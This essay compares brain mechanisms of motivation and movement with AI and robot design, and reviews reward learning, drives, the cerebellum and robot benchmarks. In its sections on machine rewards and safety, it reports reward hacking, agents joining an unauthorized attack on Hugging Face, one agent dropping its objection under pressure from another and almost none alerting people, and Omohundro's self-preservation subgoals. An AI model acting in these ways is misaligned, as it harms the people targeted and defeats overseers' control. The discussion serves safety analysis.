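Hormones and nutrients normally signal the body's energy level to the AgRP neurons, but the rest of the brain responds to the neurons' activity whatever caused it. A robot's battery gauge could supply the same kind of signal. However, in 2015 Zachary Knight's laboratory found that the neurons quieten within seconds when a hungry mouse finds food, before it has eaten any. Unlike a simple gauge, they seem to respond to the prospect of being fed as well as to the shortage.

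### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested whether an animal can want something it has only ever learned to avoid. They briefly pushed a metal lever into each rat's cage, then squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats came to find the lever repulsive and kept away from it. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium and showed them the lever again, without the salt water. The rats rushed to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

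Salt deficiency is a good state for such a test because laboratory rats almost never experience it, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out. These rats had only ever found intense saltiness disgusting, and they approached the lever before tasting it again.

A stored value can't easily produce this. Suppose the salt water is worth −10 and the rat has learned V(lever) = −10. The formula changes that number only when something happens after the lever appears, so when the lever next appears, V is still −10 and the rat should keep away. The rat would have to taste the salt and like it several times before V rose above zero. A programmer could make V depend on the body's salt level as well as the lever, but a learner that had never been short of salt would have no experience from which to learn the values for low salt.

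Researchers have built models that derive the reward from the body's needs. In one version, the reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the distance between the body's state and its ideal:

r = (distance before) − (distance after)

If the ideal sodium level is 100 and a mouthful of salt water adds 10, a rat at 100 goes from 0 to 10 away from the ideal, so r is −10. A rat at 80 goes from 20 away to 10, so r is +10. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a term like this to a standard reward-learning model and reproduces how dopamine responses to the taste of salt change with need. This explains the response to the taste, but to respond to the lever, the rat must also remember that the lever means salt and recalculate the lever's value from its current needs. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice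 and learning in the basal ganglia* also treats value as something the body's state can change immediately.

Even so, the chemistry of this change is unclear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to salt when the body needs it, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum central to reward, did not change the appetite for salt. Drives also affect one another. According to *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), hunger alters social behaviour and parenting, which is a problem for a theory that gives each need its own ideal level.

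The salt lever experiment shows that a learner which stores only a score for each situation will be slow to adapt when its goals change. Engineers can avoid this problem by building a program that stores which outcome follows which signal and scores outcomes against its current goal. Planning programs have worked this way for decades, and a language model can do something similar when its user tells it that priorities have changed.

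### How an instinct could recognise a new idea

The lever also poses a problem for Byrnes's division between learning and steering. The hypothalamus detects the need for salt but doesn't represent levers, while the rat's knowledge of levers is stored in circuits that formed during its life. The genome can't connect the two in advance because it can't specify which neurons will represent a lever.

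Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which Marblestone explains in *Asterisk*. In the case of the child and the stove, they would work like this:

1. The burn triggers an innate pain signal in the steering subsystem, which needs no learning to detect it.
2. A Thought Assessor in the learning subsystem tries to predict that signal. It begins with inputs from many neurons whose meaning the genome couldn't have anticipated.
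3. The real signal acts as the correct answer. Inputs that helped to predict the pain, such as those active at the sight of the stove, keep their influence, and irrelevant ones, such as the sound of the radio, lose it.
4. A week later the child thinks of touching the ring, and the assessor predicts pain before there is any.
5. The steering subsystem receives this prediction and responds with fear or a negative reward. It has never needed a concept of a stove.

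In a 2020 post, Byrnes applied the idea to the salt experiment. An assessor learns that the lever predicts the taste of salt. The hypothalamus has an innate response to that taste, and the response depends on how much the body needs salt. When the need increases, the lever becomes attractive without new learning.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, mostly in and around the striatum. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict goosebumps, crying or fleeing. Marblestone gives laughter as an example. On Byrnes's account, a circuit in the hypothalamus makes a baby laugh when it detects slight danger in a safe setting, as in tickling or peekaboo. An assessor that learns to predict this reaction could gradually extend it to jokes, which evolution can't have built a detector for. Shame in front of an admired colleague would work similarly.

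Researchers have measured some of the brain activity involved in motivation. They have found circuits active in tickled rats, and neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons change their firing according to whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. So reward in a bird can depend on its audience and on how what it has just sung compares with something it learned.

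Researchers have distinguished about 20 types of dopamine neuron in fruit flies. These types send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, which is good evidence that flies, at least, do not have a single, all-purpose reward signal.

The assessors are still a hypothesis. Nobody has recorded from a circuit and shown that it learns to predict one innate reaction, passes the prediction to the hypothalamus and so turns a learned concept into a source of reward. The songbird needs something that compares its notes with a remembered song, but that could be a circuit specialised for song rather than one example of a general arrangement. Marblestone himself thinks that testing the theory would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

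Some evidence from computing suggests that the general approach can work. Marblestone cites a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues that began with an innate detector for one object making another move. The model used this detector to learn what hands look like, and then used hands to learn where people are looking. The crude innate signal was enough to start it learning the much subtler concept of gaze direction.

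### Rewards for machines

Engineers have mostly given machines motivation more directly, by writing the reward into the program. This works well when the reward measures exactly what they want, as in chess. When it doesn't, the program may find a way to score well without doing the job. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

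A score that comes too rarely causes the opposite trouble. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before earning any points. DeepMind's program of 2015 tried things at random, hardly ever reached the key, and scored zero. One remedy is a curiosity bonus, which adds a reward for surprise:

total reward = game reward + β · (how badly the program predicted what it saw)

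Here β sets how much curiosity counts. The bonus fades as a place becomes familiar, which pushes the program to go elsewhere. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues used this kind of bonus to beat the average human score at Montezuma's Revenge. But anything unpredictable earns the bonus, and researchers found that a screen of changing images could distract a simple curious program from exploring a maze. In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues scored far higher with a program that kept a list of the places it had reached, returned to promising ones and explored from there. A program therefore needs some way of seeking out the unfamiliar to play the game well, but it doesn't need a feeling of curiosity or even a reward for surprise.

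Most of what people want from a machine has no score. For these cases, developers ask people to compare two answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. It gives each answer a number, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The main model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to specify in a formula. OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in 2022 reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more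 than a hundred times larger.

A reward model does a job similar to a Thought Assessor's. It starts from a network full of learned concepts and learns which of them predict a simple outside signal, a person's approval. Engineers can therefore attach a crude signal to ideas that nobody listed in advance, which looked like the hardest part of the brain's system to reproduce, and they managed this without knowing how the brain does it. The likeness is limited because developers usually stop the feedback when they release the model, whereas an animal's drives keep correcting it all its life.

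### Does a capable machine need drives of its own?

The physicist Claudius Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, argues that any universal intelligence needs something like emotion. He reasons that an intelligence in an open world can do countless things but knows little about the future and has limited time and computing power. It can't calculate which action would best serve its long-term interests, so it needs a quick way to choose what to aim for now. In people, chemicals that spread through large areas of the brain do this by shifting the whole system between moods, such as focused work and curious exploration. An animal also has to divide its day between foraging, rest, company and other activities, and Gros thinks it seeks a balance among them instead of maximising any one. To show how goals change, he describes a chess player who wants to beat a rival but lose, not too obviously, to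 his own child.

Gros exempted what he called focused AI, such as a chess program, because people choose its tasks. He thought it unlikely that a highly intelligent robot would wait without emotion in a corner until its boss called. Language models now come fairly close to that description, since they handle a wide range of subjects and do nothing until somebody gives them a task. They show that a system can be far more general than a chess program without solving the problem he thought central. They don't refute his argument about choosing long-term goals, because people still do that for them. But he also concluded too quickly that the brain's solution is the only one, since a fast rule for choosing goals need not resemble a mood.

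In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes makes the narrower claim that a machine needs a few drives early in training. He reasons that a capable system trying to invent a better solar cell doesn't need innate curiosity, because experience will have taught it that seeking information helps, but a system that knows nothing can't have learned this yet. Curiosity alone might not be enough, since without something like the mechanism that draws newborns to faces, the system could spend forever finding patterns in clouds.

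Language models mostly skip this early stage. Their developers first train them on text, which consists of things people found worth writing down, so the choice of data largely substitutes for an inborn interest in people. Byrnes's claim is more persuasive for a machine that must learn about the world from its own actions, as a baby does.

The opposing view is that goals acquired in training are enough, without a separate set of drives. Some of its support comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued, as *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recounts, that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any goal will develop certain subgoals. A system whose goal is to finish a report has a reason to keep itself running and to obtain the computing power it needs, even though nobody gave it a fear of death or a desire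 for resources.

AI agents also persist at long tasks without anything like hunger. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face that lasted several days. Nobody had told them to carry it out. The attack was alarming, but it showed that the agents could keep a goal.

It is harder to say how much of an agent's persistence is its own. *Artificial Id* (2026) observes that current agents get much of their direction from the software around the model, which may keep calling the model until the task passes a test. The paper proposes a separate component, an "id", that would influence what the system keeps pursuing while a reasoning component works out how, but it doesn't test the two together. Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, quoted in Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), write that today's systems "generally lack goal systems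 of their own" and that their goals belong largely to their designers. A person's goal, by contrast, can organise their behaviour for a decade.

A machine certainly needs some way to rate outcomes and stay on a task. For remote office work, it probably doesn't need brain-like innate drives, because managers, training and surrounding software can supply most of what drives do for an animal. A one-in-five chance that it does need them seems reasonable, and the figure should be higher for a machine that has to choose its own projects for years. If it does need them, the chance that a developer must copy cells and molecules is lower than for memory, perhaps one in fifty, because drives reach the learner as signals, and Aponte and colleagues could produce one with light. The main reason not to go lower is Byrnes's own worry that some innate reactions have no simple purpose from which a programmer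 could reconstruct them.

### Does a safe one?

A machine could be capable without human-like drives and still need them to be safe. Zador makes a version of this argument in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 5 October 2026). He writes that a small set of wants durably controls a much larger cognitive system in the brain, and that AI developers should learn from this.

Zador's example is the attack on Hugging Face. Before running code on the company's servers, one agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent urged it to continue, and it dropped the objection and went back to work. A few agents left, but almost none tried to alert a person. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and didn't care. He defines both words by what can be observed. A system knows that an action is harmful if it has some internal representation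 of the harm, and it cares if that representation changes how it acts. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* quotes a similar complaint by the philosopher John Haugeland from 1979, that computers "don't give a damn".

The definition is useful because researchers can test for caring without deciding whether a machine feels anything. They can change the internal representation of harm and see whether the behaviour changes. But the definition also makes caring a matter of degree. By this definition, the agent that objected cared only briefly, until slight pressure from another agent outweighed its concern. Zador wants the durability of hunger, which the AgRP experiment illustrates, since a signal from a small group of cells overrode all the mouse's bodily signals of fullness.

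Language models may already have internal states that meet his definition. Cameron Berg of Reciprocal Research and colleagues reported pain-like patterns of activity in 25 models, according to Nautilus' *Can AI “Feel” Pain?*. In one test, Qwen 2.5 pressed a button that relieved the "pain" even when this made its work worse or harmed the user. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed and doesn't settle whether the model feels anything. If the result holds up, a state that nobody designed as a drive can affect a model's choices.

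Durable control by a want is an advantage only if the want is good, since an addict's craving is durable too. Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into those that intelligence requires, the others that humans have, and anything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He places kindness, guilt and fairness in the second group. His evidence, which comes partly from people he has known, is that some high-functioning sociopaths understand the world, themselves and language perfectly well without the usual social instincts. If capability doesn't require kindness, a developer who builds only what capability requires will leave it out. Byrnes expects this to happen by default, and adds that nobody knows how to build in a drive to do what a supervisor wants.

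Copying human social instincts would not guarantee safety either. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes three ways it could fail. The machine might extend its concern to the wrong beings. Human honesty and helpfulness may depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a far more intelligent machine. And a strong desire for particular results might eventually crowd out the desire to behave well.

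Others think that safety doesn't require human-like motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Heylighen (2026), in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, goes further and finds the lack of drives reassuring. Living things must maintain themselves or die, so things can be good or bad for them, whereas current models don't have to maintain themselves. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack did harm in pursuit of a task without needing to protect themselves, which weakens this reassurance.

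Hunger also stops once an animal has eaten, a feature that may be useful for AI safety. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests satisfying an AI's unintended desires when they are easy to satisfy, such as a wish for a high score, so that it has less reason to cheat. According to the post, a satisfied AI might also try less hard, and the approach would stop being safe once such systems were much more powerful than people.

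## Motor control in brains and machines

A drive is useless to an animal that can't act on it. The mice without dopamine, for example, starved beside their food. A machine can often act without moving a body, such as by sending an email. The need for motor control therefore depends on what the AI is expected to do, even more than the need for memory or motivation does.

A machine that does all human work needs motor control because some of that work is physical, but one that does only remote office work needs it only if intelligence itself depends on moving a body. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles from early in life, may never crawl or walk, yet they usually develop normal intelligence. Most can still look around, speak and use their hands a little, so they aren't evidence about a mind with no body at all. Language models come closer to that case, though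 they learned from the writing of people with bodies. The chance that a machine doing office work needs more motor control than moving a pointer seems small, perhaps one in fifty.

It is an open question whether a robot doing physical work must control its body with the brain's algorithms and, if so, in how much detail it must copy them.

### Feedback that arrives late

Signals from the eyes, skin and muscles take time to reach the brain. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* reports that nerve fibres alone delay a reflex by about 10 milliseconds in a shrew and 100 in an elephant. *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* (Miall, Christensen and colleagues, 2007) gives estimates of 100 to 300 milliseconds for people using vision to correct a movement. A hand moving at 2 metres a second travels 20 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so it has already moved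 on when the brain registers its position.

Suppose a hand is 20 centimetres from a cup. Every 100 milliseconds, a controller moves it by a fraction g of the distance that seems to remain:

x ← x + g · (20 − reported x)

The table shows the hand's position in centimetres when each report is 100 milliseconds old.

| Controller | Start | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms | 500 ms | 600 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
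| Full correction (g = 1) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter correction (g = 0.25) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 13.8 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Full correction, with prediction | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first controller pushes the hand past the cup because the latest position reading still places the hand at the start. It then overcorrects and never settles, a cycle that *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* also describes. The second controller settles, but only by moving slowly. The third reaches the cup and stops because it stores the 20-centimetre movement it has just commanded and adds that distance to the outdated reading.

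That controller uses an internal model, a stand-in for the body that it can consult without waiting. *Consensus Paper. Cerebellar Reserve* distinguishes two types. A forward model takes a command and predicts what the senses will report. An inverse model takes a desired movement and works out the command that would produce it. Predictions drift, so a good controller also corrects them whenever a measurement arrives:

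estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

K, the weight given to sensory feedback, is close to 1 when the senses are reliable and close to 0 when they are noisy. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published a method for choosing the best K for a wide class of systems, and NASA's engineers used it to navigate to the Moon. Engineers therefore had a good algorithm for this problem before neuroscientists knew whether the brain used a similar one.

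Miall and colleagues looked for signs of prediction in the human cerebellum. Volunteers who could not see their arm moved it slowly to the right until a sound told them to point quickly at a target. On half the trials, the researchers disturbed the cerebellum with three magnetic pulses just after the sound. The volunteers then set off in slightly the wrong direction, as if they had planned the movement from where the hand had been 138 milliseconds earlier. When another group started by moving left, the error went the other way. The pulses had little effect on direction when the arm was at rest, as expected, since the hand's earlier position was still correct. Pulses to other places also made pointing somewhat less accurate, probably because they are startling, but the effect was smaller than with pulses to the cerebellum.

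### How the cerebellum could learn to predict

David Marr, before he proposed his three levels, published a theory in 1969 of how the cerebellum learns. James Albus published a similar one in 1971. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells each receive well over 100,000 weak inputs, which carry information about the body and the commands sent to it. Each also receives one very powerful input, a climbing fibre from the inferior olive. In both theories, the climbing fibre is the teacher. In Albus's version, when it reports an error, the weak inputs that were active at the time lose strength:

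Δw = −η · (input's activity) · (error signal)

Purkinje cells hold back the neurons they connect to, so weakening their inputs releases a movement they had been suppressing. The theory may also explain why the cerebellum needs so many neurons, most of them tiny granule cells. The granule cells could give each situation its own pattern of activity, with little overlap between patterns, so correcting one movement leaves the others intact. The hippocampus may keep memories from interfering with one another in the same way.

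Researchers have argued ever since about the climbing fibre's role as a teacher. One objection is that a climbing fibre seems to fire all or nothing, which would signal an error to a Purkinje cell but not the error's size. Najafi and Medina (2013), in *Beyond “all-or-nothing” climbing fibers*, argued that the signals are graded. Otis, Mathews and colleagues (2012), in *How do climbing fibers teach?*, write that experiments have confirmed that climbing fibres can drive some kinds of motor learning, but that changes elsewhere in the circuit probably contribute too.

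The best recent evidence comes from teaching mice to blink at a signal. *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning* (2024) found that stimulating climbing fibres could replace the usual puff of air to the eye, and that even a slight reduction in the fibres' signals prevented learning entirely. But blinking is a very simple movement, and a conference abstract, *CLIMBING FIBER INSTRUCTIVE SIGNALS FOR LOCOMOTOR LEARNING*, describes the fibres' role in walking as unknown.

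Engineers don't have to wait for the answer, because the rule can be written in one line and they already train networks on their errors. *Evaluation of Teaching Signals for Motor Control in the Cerebellum during Real-World* describes running a model of the cerebellum on a real robot. Building it meant deciding whether the teaching signal should represent an error in the movement or in the command, which biologists still dispute.

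### A woman without a cerebellum

*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She went to hospital because of dizziness and nausea, and scans showed fluid where the cerebellum should have been. She first stood unaided at four and walked at seven, and she never ran or jumped. Other people couldn't understand her speech until she was six. As an adult she walked unsteadily, slurred her words slightly and tended to misjudge the distance when she touched her nose. She understood language normally, and she had married and had a daughter.

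Yu and colleagues concluded that other parts of the brain can take over much of the cerebellum's work if it is missing from the start. However, in Gizmodo's *Doctors discover a woman with no cerebellum*, the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein called the idea that people without a cerebellum have no symptoms an "oral tradition", and said that every documented case involved serious trouble learning to move normally.

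A later test found a kind of learning that the rest of the brain could not take over. In *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception in a rare case* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2018), a 26-year-old woman without a cerebellum, probably the same patient, did not learn to blink at a signal despite a week of intensive training. She also misjudged intervals, making those under a second too long and longer ones too short.

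On whether the brain's parts are separable, the two studies suggest that the cerebellum specializes in precise timing learned from errors, and also helps with many tasks that other brain tissue can do less well. They fit only loosely with Karpathy's suggestion that cognition may not need a cerebellum. The woman had a mild mental impairment, and nobody can tell how much of it came from her brain rather than her lack of schooling. A robot has less need for this kind of learned timing because it can measure milliseconds with a clock.

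### From spinal cord to cortex

Circuits below the cerebellum and cortex can produce whole movements. In 1966 Mark Shik, Fyodor Severin and Grigori Orlovsky cut through the brainstems of cats, which disconnected the forebrain from the body, and put the animals on a treadmill. When they electrically stimulated a small area of the brainstem below the cut, the cats walked. A stronger current made them trot and then gallop. In other experiments, cats with a severed spinal cord learned to step with their hind legs on a moving treadmill. So the spinal cord can time the leg muscles, and the brainstem needs to supply little more than a signal to start walking and set the speed.

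The higher layers add to this but do not simply control it. BrainFacts' *Brain Mechanisms of Skill Learning* explains that the basal ganglia and cerebellum influence movement both through the motor cortex and through brainstem pathways that bypass it.

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, rewarded rats for pressing a lever twice, about 0.7 seconds apart. Over months of practice, each rat developed its own routine of movements that filled the gap. The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex on both sides, and the rats performed the same routines on their first day back. But rats that lost the motor cortex before training never acquired such a routine. Olveczky (2015), whose laboratory did the work, reports that the learning test compared 15 intact rats with 11 that had lesions. According to Harvard Gazette's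 *Creatures of habit* (2015), he and nearly all his colleagues had assumed that learned skills come from the motor cortex.

The motor cortex seems to train structures beneath it, probably including the part of the striatum that deals with movement. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum during motor skill learning and execution*, rats without it failed to master the lever task in 30,000 trials, and some still failed after more than 60,000.

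Kawai's task was always the same, and it required no fine use of the paws. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) had rats press three levers in a given order. Six rats practised a single order until it was automatic, and five of them recovered it within days of losing the motor cortex. The sixth had been reaching the levers from a contorted posture, which may need finer control. Seven other rats followed lights that showed which lever came next, in an order that kept changing. After the same operation, they did no better than chance, about one success in twelve, and a month of retraining didn't restore their performance. They could still press a single lever without difficulty, but they couldn't follow the changing order.

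When rats practised one order until it was automatic but also used the same presses in the changing task, even the automatic order came to depend on the cortex. The cortex's involvement in a movement can also change within a second. In the preprint *Dynamic engagement of the motor cortex in controlling movement*, Dragoi, Loschinskey and colleagues (2026) briefly silenced the cortex while mice were licking for water. By the fourth lick, this made no difference as long as no more water was due. After the researchers retrained the same mice to expect a possible second drop, silencing the cortex at the fourth lick disrupted their licking.

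These lesion studies distinguish teaching a movement from performing it, and to that extent they support the subsystem camp. They also show that assigning each part of the brain a fixed job is too simple, since whether a movement depends on the cortex can change with what else the animal has learned and what it expects next. The rat results may also understate how much people depend on the cortex. Mizes and colleagues note that rats rely on it less than primates do, and a stroke in the human motor cortex often causes lasting weakness and clumsiness in the hand.

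The basal ganglia control movements from moment to moment, in addition to selecting actions, which is how their role is usually described. Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, found that silencing one of the basal ganglia's output stations for 12.5 milliseconds was enough to abort a mouse's reach. Exciting it for the same length of time made the paw move faster and along a different path. An engineer who built only an action selector would leave out this control.

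### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that the evolutionarily old abilities to see and move would be the hardest parts of intelligence to build. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could already match adults at checkers and on some intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by how long each ability has been evolving. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people are so good at them that they don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, so the human version is probably crude and fairly easy to match.

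The argument depends on older abilities being harder to engineer, but the order in which machines have acquired abilities does not fit this pattern well. Recognising objects by sight is far older than language, yet artificial networks became good at it first, in the 2010s. Walking on four legs is much older than using tools, and robots are better at walking. In 2020 researchers in Zurich trained a four-legged robot, almost entirely in simulation, to cross mud, snow and rubble without cameras. Robots have more trouble with buttons and zips, which are very recent in evolutionary terms, although the hands people use to fasten them are much older.

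The amount of training data available explains this order better. The web provided labelled pictures and text. A simulator can generate years of walking practice in a few hours, because the physics of a stiff leg on the ground is fairly easy to approximate. Cloth, food and cables are much harder to simulate, and nobody has a record of the forces in people's fingers as they work. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 750 million hours, or some 85,000 years, to read them. The company Physical Intelligence trained its first general robot model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In 2025, the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated a similar gap of about 100,000 years.

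High costs and limited commercial interest also slowed progress in robotics. Willow Garage's PR2, a popular two-armed research robot, cost $400,000 in 2010, while in 2024 Unitree offered a small humanoid from $16,000. Software can reach a million customers almost for free, but every robot has to be built, insured and repaired, and it often competes with low-wage workers. These obstacles are unrelated to how deeply motor control is rooted in biology, and money can reduce them.

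Moravec's explanation may still be partly right. Evolution gave animals bodies and reflexes that let them learn a new movement with little practice, so a colt learns to walk in far less than 10,000 hours. Robots may need so much data because they lack this inherited start.

### Building from the bottom up

Rodney Brooks used the evolutionary argument to guide his robot designs. In 1986, at MIT, he proposed building robots in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors on its own. The lowest layer keeps the robot from bumping into things, the next makes it wander, and another sends it towards distant places. A higher layer can override the signals in a lower one. If the higher layer fails, the lower ones keep working, much as the cats on the treadmill kept walking. Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis used this design to scramble over obstacles without a map or a central plan.

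The likeness to the nervous system may be partly accidental. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), the neuroengineer thought that Brooks could have based the idea on neuroscience but might have come up with it independently. The approach worked best for simple jobs, and iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, began selling a robot vacuum cleaner in 2002. However, designers had to write each layer by hand, and the layers became harder to coordinate as their number grew.

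Zador and 26 colleagues, among them Marblestone and Ölveczky, revived the bottom-up programme in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal must match a living one at dealing with its surroundings. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel jump through trees. They argued that other animals have most of the abilities people use to sense and move, so a machine that matched an animal would be much closer to human abilities.

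The test is a good target for robots because it requires an animal's flexibility in unpredictable places, where machines are weak. As a route to general AI, it has the same weakness as Zador's advice to build a mouse first, since language models have come a long way without either. The test also measures only behaviour, so an artificial squirrel that passed would show that its algorithm was good enough, but not that real squirrels use the same one.

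### A virtual rat

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) compared the algorithms directly in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*. They filmed freely moving rats with six cameras while recording neurons in the motor cortex and the striatum, and built a simulated rat with 38 joints that a network could drive. Fifty times a second, the network received the state of the simulated body and the positions that the real rat took over the next fifth of a second or less. It had to produce the forces that would move the simulated body into those positions, which makes it an inverse model. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for matching the real rat.

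After training on 847 five-second clips, the network could also imitate movements it had never seen. In both brain regions, its internal activity predicted the firing of the real rats' neurons better than any measurement of the rats' movements, such as posture or speed. The networks that imitated rats best also had the most rat-like internal activity. In 2025 the team found a bug that had wrongly excluded some neurons. In *Author Correction*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data with 3,831 neurons instead of 2,092 and reported that their conclusions were unchanged.

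A standard kind of network, with no built-in cerebellum, spinal cord or realistic neurons, developed activity organised somewhat like that in a rat's brain when it was trained to move a rat's body. If a general learner arrives at parts of the brain's solution by itself, engineers can get those parts without copying them.

The comparison is limited because the network was given where the body should move next, so its task didn't include choosing what to do. Predicting neurons' activity also doesn't establish what those neurons are for. The network predicted motor cortex activity well during everyday behaviour, but rats can still perform much of that behaviour after losing the motor cortex.

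### Robots in late 2026

Developers now build general-purpose robots in much the same way as language models. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and produces movements. It usually starts from a network trained on pictures and text, so it can recognize a cup before it controls an arm. Physical Intelligence reported in April 2025 that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In the company's tests, a model trained in about 100 places did nearly as well in a new home as one that had also trained in that home.

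Such claims are hard for outsiders to check. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that tests on real robots are slow, expensive and open to bias, and that general-purpose models still struggle in ordinary surroundings. Most published success rates come from teams testing their own models, sometimes alongside a rival's. The table gives recent results from *WLA³* (2026), *X2Real* (2026) and *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026).

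| Model | Tested by | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WLA³ | Its developers, real robot | Familiar tasks; new positions, lighting or background | 82% |
| π0.5 | WLA³'s developers, real robot | The same | 66% |
| eVTA₀-RLER | Its developers, real robot | Taking a carrot off a moving conveyor, under conditions unlike training | 17 of 25 |
| wall-oss-preview | Its developers, in simulation | Tabletop tasks, as in training | 54% |
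| The same | The same | Tabletop tasks, under conditions unlike training | 34% |
| DreamZero | X2Real's team, in simulation | Tabletop tasks, as in training | 5% |

The highest figure, WLA³'s 82%, is for tasks it had trained on. WLA³ and π0.5 had both learned from demonstrations of the six tasks in their test, so the test shows that they can cope with a different lamp or background, not that they can do a new job in a new house. The figures for π0.5 and DreamZero come from outside teams with a competing model. DreamZero succeeded only 5% of the time, but it scored 34 out of 100 for progress, so it often completed part of a task before failing. Even 82% is low for housework. If clearing a table took ten such steps and the robot couldn't retry, it would finish 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰).

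Scores are more independent when a test's organisers don't enter a model of their own. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed on 50 long household tasks in simulated homes, and the winner scored about 26%, counting partial credit. That result is almost a year old, and newer models may do better. In RoboArena, laboratories compare pairs of models on real robots without knowing which model is which.

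Testing robots may become cheaper. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a network that takes only the first camera image and a robot's commands and generates a video of what would happen. GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. Across six models from RoboArena, a small sample, the estimated success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.98. The network is a forward model by the definition used for the cerebellum. Its developers built it because prediction is useful, and they used it to evaluate robots rather than control them.

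Some robots also have layers that resemble the brain's in running at different speeds. Figure's Helix, announced in February 2025, has a large network that interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second and a small one that controls the upper body 200 times a second. In January 2026 the company added a third network, which handles balance and runs 1,000 times a second. π0.5 is less divided, since a single model writes the next step in words and then produces the movement. In most robots, simple feedback loops in the motors also hold each joint in place, roughly as a stretch reflex does. Developers use fast and slow layers because large networks take time to run, so robots have delays too. Physical Intelligence handles the delay by planning movements in batches. While the robot performs one batch, the model computes the next, allowing for the movements the robot will make in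 the meantime.

A rat's motor cortex trains lower structures that can then produce the learned movements without it, and the cerebellum keeps correcting movements throughout life. These systems mostly lack both abilities, and a robot's weights usually stay fixed once it leaves the laboratory. In 2021 Ashish Kumar and colleagues built a walking robot with a partial substitute. Its network inferred from the last half-second of movement whether the ground was slippery or the load heavy, and it adjusted its steps without changing any weights. But a robot that fumbles the same drawer every morning needs to learn from its mistakes, which is again the problem of continual learning.

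There seems to be about a one in ten chance that a machine doing physical work needs an algorithm from the brain that engineers don't already have. That excludes prediction and the use of fast and slow control layers, since robots already have both. If the machine does need a new algorithm, there is perhaps a one in fifty chance that engineers would also have to copy the brain's cells and molecules, because the leading theory of the cerebellum can be stated as a short rule and the virtual rat's controller had no realistic neurons.

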